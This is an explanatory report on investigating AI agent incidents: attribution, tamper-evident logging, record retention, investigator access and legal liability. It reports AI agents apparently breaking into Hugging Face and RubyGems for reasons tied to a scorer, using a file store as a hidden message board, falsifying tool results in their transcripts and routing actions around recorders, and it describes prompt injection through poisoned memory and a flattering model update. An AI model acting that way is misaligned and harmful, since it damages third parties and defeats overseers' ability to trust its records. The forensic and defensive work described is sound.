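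Investigators can also claim more than their records support even when they make no claim about motive. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 64 saved actions by AI agents in a simulated bank. They had asked the agents to list, before each action, the inputs the agents were basing it on, using labels such as "in-3". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as investigators. Given a value such as the account number in a transfer, they had to report which earlier records contained it and which of those the agent had cited.

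A label identifies a record only if the investigator has the table that matches labels to records. When the researchers withheld this table, the correct answer about the citation was "not enough evidence" in 28 of the 64 cases. Sonnet gave that answer only twice. It made an unsupported claim in the other 26 cases, and 22 of these claims matched the complete record. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, 12 of them correct. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple matching program answered correctly, or correctly declined to answer, every time.

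Checking only whether the answers were right would have given Sonnet credit for 22 guesses. Comparing its answers with the other model's would not have caught all of them, because in 11 cases both models made the same correct but unsupported claim. The agents' own accounts did not help the models find where a value had appeared. When the researchers added these accounts to the tool log, Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63, but these differences are too small to show that the accounts did harm.

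In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and cited "in-3". The log alone shows that the number appeared in the bill before the transfer. The table also shows that the agent cited the bill. If the user's original request is missing, an investigator can't tell whether the user had supplied the account number. These records also don't establish that the bill caused the agent to choose that account. To test that, someone would have to run the agent again with a different bill.

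The study used only one simulated bank and 13 tasks, with no human investigators. The researchers deliberately removed the tables, so the results don't show how often real systems fail to keep them.

### Exclude the explanation or follow it up

Sardianos and colleagues would exclude a model's explanation of its own behaviour from any finding about causes. Their HANSARD design keeps such explanations on file but treats them as "not testimony". One reason is that an agent that expects an investigation may write innocent-sounding explanations. Another is that if a developer penalises a model for incriminating reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out and misbehave anyway.

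The first concern applies mainly to explanations that excuse the agent. It is a weaker objection to the Hugging Face transcripts, in which the agents incriminated themselves and apparently did not expect anyone to read their reasoning. An investigator who excludes self-reports from findings about causes can still report what an agent wrote. If an agent wrote that Hugging Face was outside its task and then attacked it, a misunderstanding is less likely. Whether the agent attacked because it wanted to learn about the scorer is a causal question, and its reasoning alone can't settle it.

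The stated reason is still useful because it can suggest an experiment that nobody would otherwise have thought to run. The agents' belief about the scorer came from the ExploitGym paper, so in a closed simulation an investigator could give half of them a version edited to state that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted their flags and left the simulated Hugging Face alone while the others attacked it, that would be strong evidence that the belief about the scorer caused the attacks. If both groups attacked equally often, the stated reason probably did not cause the attacks.

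## What must be recorded while the system runs

An investigator who wanted to rerun the Hugging Face attack with an edited ExploitGym paper would need the agents' exact inputs, the version of their model and everything their tools had returned. These usually have to be recorded during the run, because the model retains nothing afterward and the harness keeps only what its builder programmed it to keep. If the builder logs only outputs to save disk space, investigators may be unable to tell the model's mistakes from the harness's.

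### Which record bears on which suspect

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for deciding which records to keep. It sorts the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and links each kind to the records investigators could use to test for it. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back through supervision to the airline's procedures.

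System factors are features of the product that stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data, the system prompt and the harness. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a change in the system prompt. A dated copy of the prompt would be evidence that whoever edited it was responsible, and would largely rule out the training as the cause.

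Contextual factors are specific to a particular use. They include the wording of the task, the tools, the information the agent finds, and any access the agent is given beyond what its task needs. Ezell and colleagues mention a user who let an agent log in to his computer, where it made changes he hadn't intended and left the machine unusable.

Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors, which are mistakes in handling the task, into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. A coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code that does part of the job, or fail to understand that a subscription means charging the customer every month. It might build its own card form when a safer one was available, or choose the right plan but forget to handle errors. These terms describe visible flaws in the output and don't imply that a model thinks as a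 person does.

The records come in three groups. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of every component, including each model, filter and guardrail. System documentation covers versions and changes. Ezell and colleagues also propose giving investigators access to the harness code or the model in serious cases. Tool information covers what a tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and its state before and after.

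Change logs are easy to neglect because nobody needs them to debug a single conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. The log of one conversation would contain the flattery but not its cause. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which had every record, so a list of recent changes only narrows the search.

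The framework's summary table marks user prompts and retrieved material as irrelevant to cognitive errors. This seems wrong, because nobody can tell that an agent overlooked an instruction without knowing that the instruction was in its input. The full input matters for investigating nearly every possible cause, as the following table suggests.

| Suspect | Record that would implicate it | Record that would help clear it |
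|---|---|---|
| User or deployer | A request for the harmful act, or a log of someone switching off a check | A harmless request, and a list of settings that offered nothing safer |
| Model | A full input with a clear prohibition, followed by an output that ignores it | A full input from which the harness had dropped the prohibition |
| Application | Harness logs in which outside text enters unmarked, or a check passes a known danger | Logs of a check that worked until a deployer turned it off |
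| System design | Permissions, alerts and decisions that reveal a control nobody was in charge of | A named person who had the alert and the power to act on it |

Real records will rarely be this clear, and one record can point to two possible causes. The table still helps identify which records are missing. A company that has only the agent's outputs can fill in the middle column for, perhaps, the first row and no others.

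### A trace of one wrong email

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant to send the June payroll summary to the auditor. The assistant finds the auditor's address in its saved notes and asks a mail agent to send the file. The employee approves, but the full payroll, with everyone's salary and bank details, goes to a stranger. The next table lists the fields a sufficient trace would contain and what an investigator would lose without each one.

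| Field | What it contains here | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full input, with the source of every passage | The address, marked as coming from saved notes | The model may seem to have invented the address |
| Memory writes | A note made three weeks earlier, copied from a stranger's email | The trail ends at the assistant's own notes |
| Model and harness versions | A harness the builder had updated the day before | Nobody can test the right version or suspect the update |
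| Sampling settings | The degree of randomness and the random seed | A replay may take a different course for no reason but chance |
| Tool call as requested and as executed | A request for the summary, and a file search that matched the full payroll | The wrong file looks like the model's choice |
| Tool result | The mail server's acceptance of the message | Nobody can tell whether the data left the company |
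| Permissions in force and verdicts of checks | Freedom to write to any address, and a recipient check set only to warn | A check that failed looks the same as one somebody had weakened |
| Approval, with the text of the prompt | A click on "Send payroll to auditor?", with no address or file name | The click looks like informed consent |
| Delegation | The assistant's request to the mail agent | The mail agent seems to have acted on its own |

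Judging by the whole trace, most of the fault appears to lie with the application. Its harness let a stranger's email become a trusted contact, attached the wrong file and asked the employee a question she couldn't answer properly. Fields missing from the log would shift the blame towards whoever acted last. If the log contained only the outgoing message and the click, the model would seem to have chosen both the file and the address, and the employee would seem to have agreed.

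Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a similar record in *Agent Flight Recorder* and have built a prototype of about 1,500 lines. Each entry combines eight fields: the action the model proposed, the verdicts of any checks, human approval, the action the system carried out, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the code versions, and delegation. Recording the proposed action separately from the executed one would reveal that the payroll harness had attached the wrong file.

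Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the chain of thought, whereas Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between models and versions, raises privacy and property concerns, and may fall under contracts that forbid customers to log it. These are good reasons to keep it out of a record that many companies share, but much weaker reasons for a developer to delete it, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on it heavily. Developers could meet most of the objections by keeping a separate, more closely guarded copy.

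### Tying an action to an agent, a task and a person

Recording an agent's identity is of little use if many agents share the same identity. OpenAI's agents shared one Artifactory credential, so Artifactory could link every upload only to that one account. To find out which agent wrote a note, an investigator would have to compare the upload time with the traces of every agent running then. With hundreds running at once, several traces might match that time.

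Separate credentials solve much of this if the harness issues a new one for each run. When the payroll assistant starts work, the harness can record which employee made the request, give the run a number, and issue a credential that opens only the systems the task needs and expires when the task ends. Every system the assistant contacts then has the run number in its own log. If the mail provider later reports a suspicious message, the company can use the number to find the run, the request and the employee.

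Delegation breaks this chain unless the second agent also gets a credential and a record of who sent it. In Agent Flight Recorder, the mail agent's entry would include the requesting agent's identity, a pointer to the matching entry in that agent's log, and the limits of the delegated authority. When the two agents belong to different companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed token that states those limits, so that the company receiving the request can prove it didn't exceed them. They also recommend that each approval be cryptographically signed for the specific action, since anyone who can write to a log can record a manager's approval that was never given.

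Few companies could buy all this ready-made. According to Sardianos and colleagues, no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authorization back to the person who granted it.

Even a perfect credential system identifies the account, not necessarily whoever was using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used its users' credentials, so the company's access logs could at first have pointed to innocent customers. Knowing which employee started a run also doesn't settle whether she is responsible, as the payroll example suggests.

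### The RubyGems packages

On May 11 and 12, 2026, somebody used newly created accounts to submit more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the public package library for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Its staff couldn't trace the attack to anyone.

Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but couldn't work out its purpose. Many of the packages ran commands on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby code, and used them to fetch public documents from British local councils. Some packages also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a previously unreported flaw.

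Four months later, outsiders attributed the packages to agents running inside OpenAI (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). They analyzed only the public packages, and they write that they don't know why the agents chose this strategy or whether it worked, because they had no access to the chains of thought.

The evidence is uneven. A program that detects AI-written text classified the tested packages as entirely machine-written, but this doesn't show whose AI wrote them. Hundreds of package names contained "oai", 15 packages listed "oai" as their author, and one gave a contact address that began with "openai". Anyone could have added these details to embarrass OpenAI, though the fact that nobody noticed them until September may make a prank less likely.

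The agents' habits are better evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that they sought 49 of the same files as the agents that had taken over a German-language wiki, and OpenAI had already acknowledged those wiki agents as its own. Most of the other documents the May agents sought were different but similar in kind, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, considers this resemblance the most convincing point. It would have been hard to fake in May, because the wiki case was not yet public.

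OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, for what it called "benign tasks". The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts to steal keys had succeeded. RubyGems also said that it could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages. Even with full access to its own servers, the victim couldn't establish from its records what kind of attacker it had faced. Without OpenAI's confirmation, the case that its agents were involved would rest on a strong resemblance.

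The confirmation identifies the company, but the public still doesn't know which model and runs were involved, or who at OpenAI started them. A standard for declaring identity would probably not have helped RubyGems much, because agents that create accounts in bulk are unlikely to attach an honest run number to each one. A log kept by OpenAI of every outgoing connection and the run that made it would have helped, because staff could have searched it for RubyGems on the day its security team announced a "major malicious attack".

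People in the RubyGems community told the researchers that OpenAI had never informed them. Willison sees two explanations, both bad. OpenAI may have been unable to find the attack in its old logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it may have known and kept quiet. A more ordinary possibility is that the attack could be found in the logs but nobody had searched them for it yet. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its agents' activity, which fits this third explanation only slightly better than the other two.

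Kitts and colleagues found 83 more packages from June 18. If anyone had traced the May packages to OpenAI at the time, the company would have had an outside warning two months before its agents reached Hugging Face.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

OpenAI's agents also falsified some of the tool results in their transcripts, so an investigator needs a record that the agent can't write to. Sardianos and colleagues start from the assumption that the suspects produce the record. In their HANSARD design, separate programs called witnesses do the recording at five points that an agent has to pass in order to act:

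- a call to the model
- a call to a tool
- a message to another agent
- a write to memory
- a delegation of work

The witnesses are not agents and do not follow instructions in the text they record. They sign entries with keys kept in protected hardware. They also label each passage with its source as it arrives, instead of relying on the agent to track it.

In the payroll case, the witness for memory would have recorded that a stranger's address entered the assistant's notes unchecked. HANSARD treats a write like this as a warning sign and can hold a later action until a person approves it. That might have prevented the leak if the deployer had set a sensible threshold. However, Sardianos and colleagues have not calibrated these warnings or measured how much the recording would slow a busy system.

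Each witness numbers its entries. If entry 44 arrives straight after entry 42, someone or something has removed entry 43, and the system can raise an alarm immediately without knowing what entry 43 contained.

Numbers don't protect the contents, so the witnesses also link their entries in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. Each entry includes the hash H of the entry before it:

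previous(i) = H(entry i−1)

Editing entry 42 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 43. Recomputing entry 43 causes the same mismatch with entry 44, and so on to the end of the log. An attacker who controls the whole log can recompute every later entry and produce a false but consistent history. To make this detectable, the recorder has to send a recent hash somewhere the attacker can't reach. Anyone with that copy can see that the rewritten log doesn't produce the same hash.

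Agent Flight Recorder adds a step to keep this cheap. It gathers entries into batches, usually of 100, and combines the hashes in each batch into one, M. It then computes a value R for batch t that also depends on all the earlier batches:

R(t) = H(M(t) joined to R(t−1))

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish only R, on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. They tested the design by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depends on it, but the batches exposed them. They detected a complete second history, recorded separately from some point onwards, only when they compared it with the published values.

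These results follow from the mathematics, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the values for 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the system logs one entry a second and publishes in batches of 100, an intruder could still rewrite up to about the last 100 seconds of entries. They accept that a blockchain is unnecessary for a company's internal audits, where storage that nobody can overwrite is enough, and for two companies that already trust the same timestamping service. It becomes worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on someone neutral to keep the records.

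### What an unaltered record leaves out

A sealed log proves that nobody has changed its entries since the recorder sealed them, but not that the entries were true or that the recorder captured every action. An intruder who has taken over the machine can feed the recorder false entries from then on. Gaps in the numbering reveal deleted entries, but not actions that bypassed the recorder, because it never numbered them.

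In the RubyGems case, if OpenAI's harness recorded tool calls, the log might well include an agent uploading a package. The package then ran on RubyDoc.info's servers, where OpenAI had no witness, so whatever it did there left no gap in any sequence at OpenAI. Agents also used Artifactory as a message board. A witness for messages between agents would have recorded nothing there, because no agent sent a message in the usual way. A witness for tool calls could have recorded every note, but as a file upload, and somebody would still have had to realise that the files were messages.

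HANSARD therefore requires the deployer to list, before the system starts, which channels the witnesses cover and which known channels they don't. An investigator can then tell whether somebody removed missing evidence or nobody planned to collect it. The rule is sensible, but a deployer can list only the channels it has thought of, and OpenAI's agents were unusually good at finding others.

A dishonest operator is harder to guard against than a careless one, because a company that runs its own recorder can route an embarrassing action around it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make the recorder difficult to bypass, but they haven't built it. Sardianos and colleagues think that no one can defeat a dishonest recorder within a single organisation. They would let an investigator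 name a responsible party only when independent witnesses at different organisations support the finding. These witnesses would have to be arranged beforehand, since later diligence would not make up for their absence.

### Finding the right entry

A complete log can be too long to read, so its format affects what an investigator finds. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared structured entries with eight separate fields to plain logs searched by keyword. They planted failures in simulated runs, including a prompt injection that led to a destructive action, and then asked questions an investigator might ask.

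Searching the plain log for terms such as "guardrail", to find which check had evaluated the dangerous command, returned 79 entries, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.013). Asking whether the agent had delegated the action returned 13 entries, again with one correct (0.077). The plain log gave no way to rebuild the chain of events from the poisoned document to the damage. On the structured log, all five questions about the injection returned every correct entry and no others.

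An investigator could read 79 entries in an afternoon, so the first two gaps matter mainly in runs much longer than these. Losing the chain of events is more serious. The comparison also favours the new design, because the same people planted the failures, wrote the questions and chose the plain log as the baseline. They acknowledge that the plain log was weaker than a mature audit system and that the search method accounts for part of the gain. The test is good evidence that separate fields help, but not of how much they would help an outside investigator after a real attack.

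Recording itself took little time and storage. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per entry, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes, compared with 272. About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch, but that is still short compared with a typical model call. The storage figure is less reassuring because the design requires only a fingerprint of each document the agent retrieved. A fingerprint can prove that a saved copy is genuine, but an investigator still needs the copy to know what the agent read, and storing the full input of every step takes far more space.

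### Logging standards

Many builders already use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program did and how long each operation took. Its conventions for generative AI give details such as the model and the tool involved the same names across products, which makes records easier to compare. But Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that such tools are designed for a cooperative operator, who writes and reads the log and is free to change it. The log is therefore useful to an engineer looking for a bug, but much weaker as evidence in a dispute with that engineer's employer.

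Other efforts cover different parts of the problem. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standards bodies' work on logging for AI systems. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines an agent audit format with hash chains and optional signatures, though Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it includes no evaluation. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection for them.

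The protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other are further behind. According to Sardianos and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol has no audit function, and A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, provides only an identifier linking related messages. They propose building on PROV-DM, a 2013 web standard for describing where data came from, which can already record that one party acted on behalf of another. Without a shared format, the harness, the model's developer and the mail provider in the payroll case might each give the same event a different number, and an investigator would again have to match the records by timestamp.

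## Who holds the records and who can read them

An investigator would have to obtain those records before matching them, and each company decides what it keeps and who may read it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore classify investigations by access. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data. Grey-box access covers the logs, prompts, retrieved material and tool calls, but not the inside of the model. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and timing. Developers usually have white-box access, deployers grey-box access and regulators black-box access, though access is often patchier in practice.

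### One incident, three conclusions

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product, the three investigators reach these conclusions:

| Investigator | What it could examine | What it concluded | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Weights, training configuration and fine-tuning data (examples used to train the model further) | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the steering | High |
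| The firm | Prompts, retrieval store, tool calls and logs of policy checks | The suspicious retrieval entry doesn't cause the steering by itself, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
| The regulator | Reported outputs and whatever the firm handed over | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but the cause could be in the model or in its input | Low |

The regulator had to study a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, and later learned that the provider had already updated the original. The firm could test the retrieval entry because it controlled that part of the system. The negative result makes the model a more likely cause, but the test could never have revealed the poisoned examples.

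The provider's "high" confidence deserves some caution. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate and hard for anyone else to reproduce. The provider's finding is easier to believe because it is embarrassing. If the provider had reported that its training data was clean, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked.

Access to other records is sometimes more useful to an investigator than access to the model. In EchoLeak, a copy of the full input would probably have helped more than GPT-4's training data.

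Three parties had different records of the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to Dubach. OpenAI had the model, the transcripts and the training records. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts that included the chains of thought, but not the model. OpenAI had by far the most access, yet only the outside investigators identified the scorer as the main motive. Access limits what investigators can find, but their findings also depend on who they are and what they look for.

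### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, because a disk will still be there tomorrow and the contents of memory won't. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the quickest to disappear to the most lasting:

1. the model's working state in the memory of the chips that run it
2. the assembled input
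3. messages and tool calls in transit
4. the memory of the computer running the harness
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the documents available for retrieval
7. saved traces and the agent's stored notes
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the record of how the developer used it

The chips may overwrite the working state before a request finishes, and nobody has good tools for recovering it. The assembled input usually disappears with the request unless someone logged it. Retrieved documents last longer but change. If the employee in EchoLeak had deleted the stranger's email before anyone investigated, asking the same question again would have produced a different input and probably no leak.

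The developer holds most of the lasting evidence, while the customer who first notices the harm depends on records that exist only if someone had already turned on logging. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion, because the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to get. Their argument mainly concerns poisoned training data. For a prompt injection, however, the best evidence is the assembled input, which the customer could have kept.

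The exact version of the model can also disappear, because a developer may update or retire it between the incident and the investigation without telling anyone. An outsider can save only the version name that the service reported. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide "model version attestation", a timestamped record, verifiable by others, of the model version, settings and retrieved material used to produce an output. As far as they know, no such mechanism exists yet.

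Without that record, a repeat run is hard to interpret, because the result could differ by chance or because someone edited a document, a tool changed or the service sent the request to another model. If Copilot received the same question today and leaked nothing, the version that ran in January 2025 could still have been at fault.

### How long developers keep the records

The table gives the terms for business customers that connect their own software to a developer's models. OpenAI's terms are as published in early November 2026, and Anthropic's are as given in its *API and data retention* later that month.

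| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Not kept by default, except for 30 days with the Fable and Mythos models |
| Agents hosted by the developer | Until deleted | Until the customer deletes them |
| Zero retention | With OpenAI's approval | On request, but for Fable and Mythos only with express authorization |
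| Main exceptions | Longer where the law requires it or to protect OpenAI's services or others from harm | Up to two years for flagged conversations, even under zero retention |

For its other models, Anthropic says it doesn't keep prompts and outputs by default, but it also calls 30-day retention "standard". A customer that expects to rely on Anthropic's copy should ask which applies.

Under a zero-retention contract, the developer stores no prompts or responses after the model has answered, apart from exceptions like those above. The deployer's log may then be the only record of what the model received. If the harness didn't save that input, neither company can show whose part failed.

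Developers have been changing their retention terms quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models and required data to be kept for at least 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's different approach in August, "Private Safety Processing", which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests without OpenAI keeping the content. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported in September that Anthropic had reversed its policy, but the terms in force in November still require retention unless Anthropic has authorized an exception. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* names the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme as one basis for an exception.

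The company holding the copy can change too. When Fable 5 launched, AWS required customers using it through Amazon's cloud to let Amazon retain their data and share it with the model's provider. By November, according to Anthropic, the retained data stayed with the cloud company. An investigator who asks the wrong company first could lose much of the 30 days.

Thirty days is short compared with how long these failures have taken to discover. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on June 19, and its security team had documented the incident by August 12, 54 days later. Customer terms didn't apply because this was OpenAI's own training run, but if a customer had run the same agent under 30-day retention, OpenAI would have deleted its copy of the records by July 19. It could have kept them longer if an automated monitor had flagged the activity, but failures that take months to discover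 are mostly ones no monitor flagged.

Developers can keep records much longer when customers want them. For organisations covered by its Compliance API, which lets companies review their staff's use of Claude, Anthropic stores session transcripts for six years by default when Claude Code runs on users' own machines. The same mistake by the same model could therefore stay on record for six years in one product and leave no record in another.

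### Reasoning that customers can't read

Even a deployer that saves everything it receives won't have the raw chain of thought from most commercial models. Anthropic gives customers at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and on many models the field is empty by default. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer the raw text "for the time being". An unofficial copy of OpenAI's developer guide from April 2026 describes the same arrangement, with summaries available for some models.

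A summary can omit the sentence that matters. If an agent wrote that it would go beyond what the user probably meant by "old branches", the summary might mention only that it considered which branches to delete. The developer may still have the original, or may have deleted it.

Visible text may not be the model's exact words either. Matrix's *Fable 5 as an agent*, a post by a team that builds agents, describes how summaries replaced the replies the model wrote between tool calls. The team found the explanation in Amazon's user guide, which described the summarising as a beta feature. The post dates from Fable 5's launch, so the practice may have changed, but a builder should check whether its log contains the model's words or a paraphrase.

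Developers hide reasoning partly to stop distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. This commercial interest is real, but protecting it can hinder experiments. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a restriction that prevents customers from editing the messages, tools or system prompt around a block of reasoning partway through a conversation. It covers new accounts on several recent models and all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An investigator would need to make such an edit to remove a suspicious email from the history and rerun the agent from that point. Anthropic says it still supports legitimate changes by other means, so the restriction may make this replay harder without preventing it.

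Customers who download an open-weight model avoid most of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss models show the full chain of thought to whoever runs them, and nobody can update a customer's copy without the customer knowing. Customers still cannot see the training data. Where a failure would be serious, these advantages are a reasonable argument for choosing a somewhat less capable model, though the customer then has to keep all the records itself.

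### What OpenAI let outside investigators see

Wijk and colleagues had far better access than any ordinary customer or victim. On July 29, 2026, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May message board and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, but the investigators weren't allowed to check this.

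The investigators' conclusions depended on how much data OpenAI gave them. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, received about 200 more, and reported after two days that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. OpenAI later estimated that these transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back twice and, for the third visit, supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search they could understand. The final collection covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool results. If the work had ended after the planned two days, the public might never have heard about the falsification.

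The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30, so the public version paraphrases others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. Those details could have helped readers judge the developer's share of the blame. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

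OpenAI gave feedback on three drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they made some decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. These disclosures make the report more credible, but also suggest that investigators who depend on companies' invitations aren't fully independent.

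The choice of questions may have affected the debate more than the redactions did. Six questions were about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the incident. None was about OpenAI's safeguards or decisions. OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but advisers hired by the company under investigation are only a partial substitute for independent review.

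According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access that includes running the models and analysing their training data. Such access would have filled the largest technical gap in the July case. Investigators would also need staff messages and incident records to judge decisions such as the one to restart testing on July 7.

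### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Keeping full records raises serious privacy problems. The input to an office assistant may include medical details, salaries and letters from people who have never heard of the product. Very few of these records will ever help explain a failure, because most runs don't cause one. Someone whose email an assistant read has good reason to object if three companies keep copies for years.

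A store of full inputs is also an attractive target, because it can hold passwords and private documents from many systems. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents were looking for records of other agents' runs. An intruder who reached a deployer's traces might find emails there without having to break into its mailbox.

Redaction protects privacy but can easily destroy evidence. If a program had deleted every address from the payroll assistant's log before storing it, nobody could have seen that the file went to a stranger instead of the auditor. Replacing each address with a consistent code would preserve that difference. Such codes wouldn't help with a prompt injection, where the investigator needs the exact words and nobody can know in advance which ones will matter. Redaction therefore works better when investigators publish their findings than when companies first save the record.

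Sealed storage keeps the whole record but restricts who can open it. OpenAI's terms include a version for some customers who would otherwise have zero retention. OpenAI keeps their content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. This does much to protect customers from curious staff, but OpenAI still holds the evidence about its own model and could presumably delete it. With the zero-retention form of Private Safety Processing, customers must supply storage they control, which may give the deployer the same power over evidence about itself. Two copies under separate control, or one copy with a neutral custodian, would be safer. A published fingerprint can reveal that someone altered a record, but it can't restore a deleted one.

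Accredited investigators could read the sealed record under a duty of confidentiality and publish only their conclusions and the necessary extracts. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep sensitive records and give them to investigators on request, instead of putting them in public databases. This seems the best answer to the trade-secret objection, since an investigator can read a chain of thought without revealing it to competitors. But someone has to decide who qualifies as an investigator and give them a right to see the records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that there is no standard procedure for obtaining a provider's evidence, so an outsider depends on the provider's cooperation unless a court or regulator can compel it.

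Sealed storage and accredited access work best together, because an independent reviewer needs both a surviving record and permission to open it. The burden on privacy also depends on which runs a company keeps. A company has a much better reason to keep six months of full inputs for an agent that can move money or change a live database than for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

Investigators could sometimes test a model without taking it away. A developer could preserve the version involved, keep the weights on its own servers and let an accredited investigator run it with edited inputs. That would have let Wijk and colleagues test, on OpenAI's servers, whether the agents' belief about the scorer caused the attack.

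## How the law assigns the loss when the origin is disputed

A court has to decide the case even if no test has settled the origin of the failure. The loss stays with whoever suffered it, usually the victim, unless the court moves it to someone else. In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, so if the evidence about the cause is evenly balanced, the claimant loses. Missing records therefore hurt whichever side has the burden of proof, and American and European rules differ mostly in when they shift that burden.

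### What a claimant has to show

| Claim | What the claimant must show | What fails if nobody knows the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant care, fell short of it, and so caused a foreseeable loss | The link between one company's carelessness and the loss |
| Product liability | The product was defective when the defendant supplied it, and the defect caused the damage | The defect, because a customer's wrong setting might explain the same event |
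| Computer-intrusion law | The defendant intentionally or knowingly accessed a computer without authorization | Who accessed the computer, and what they knew |

Negligence is the easiest of these for the claimant because they can choose which omission to complain about. Someone suing Microsoft over a leak like EchoLeak would need to show that Microsoft had carelessly left a gap in its link filter and that the data would not have got out otherwise. They would not have to show whether the model or the classifier was more to blame. The Indian Express reported in August 2026 that civil suits over AI breaches would most likely depend on negligence, and that more frequent incidents could make it easier to argue that a breach was foreseeable.

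Claimants in product liability cases do not have to prove carelessness, but American courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot to proceed in 2025. Many American courts refuse product claims, and often negligence claims too, for financial loss without injury or property damage, so the victim of a leak may have to rely on a contract or a professional's duty of confidence.

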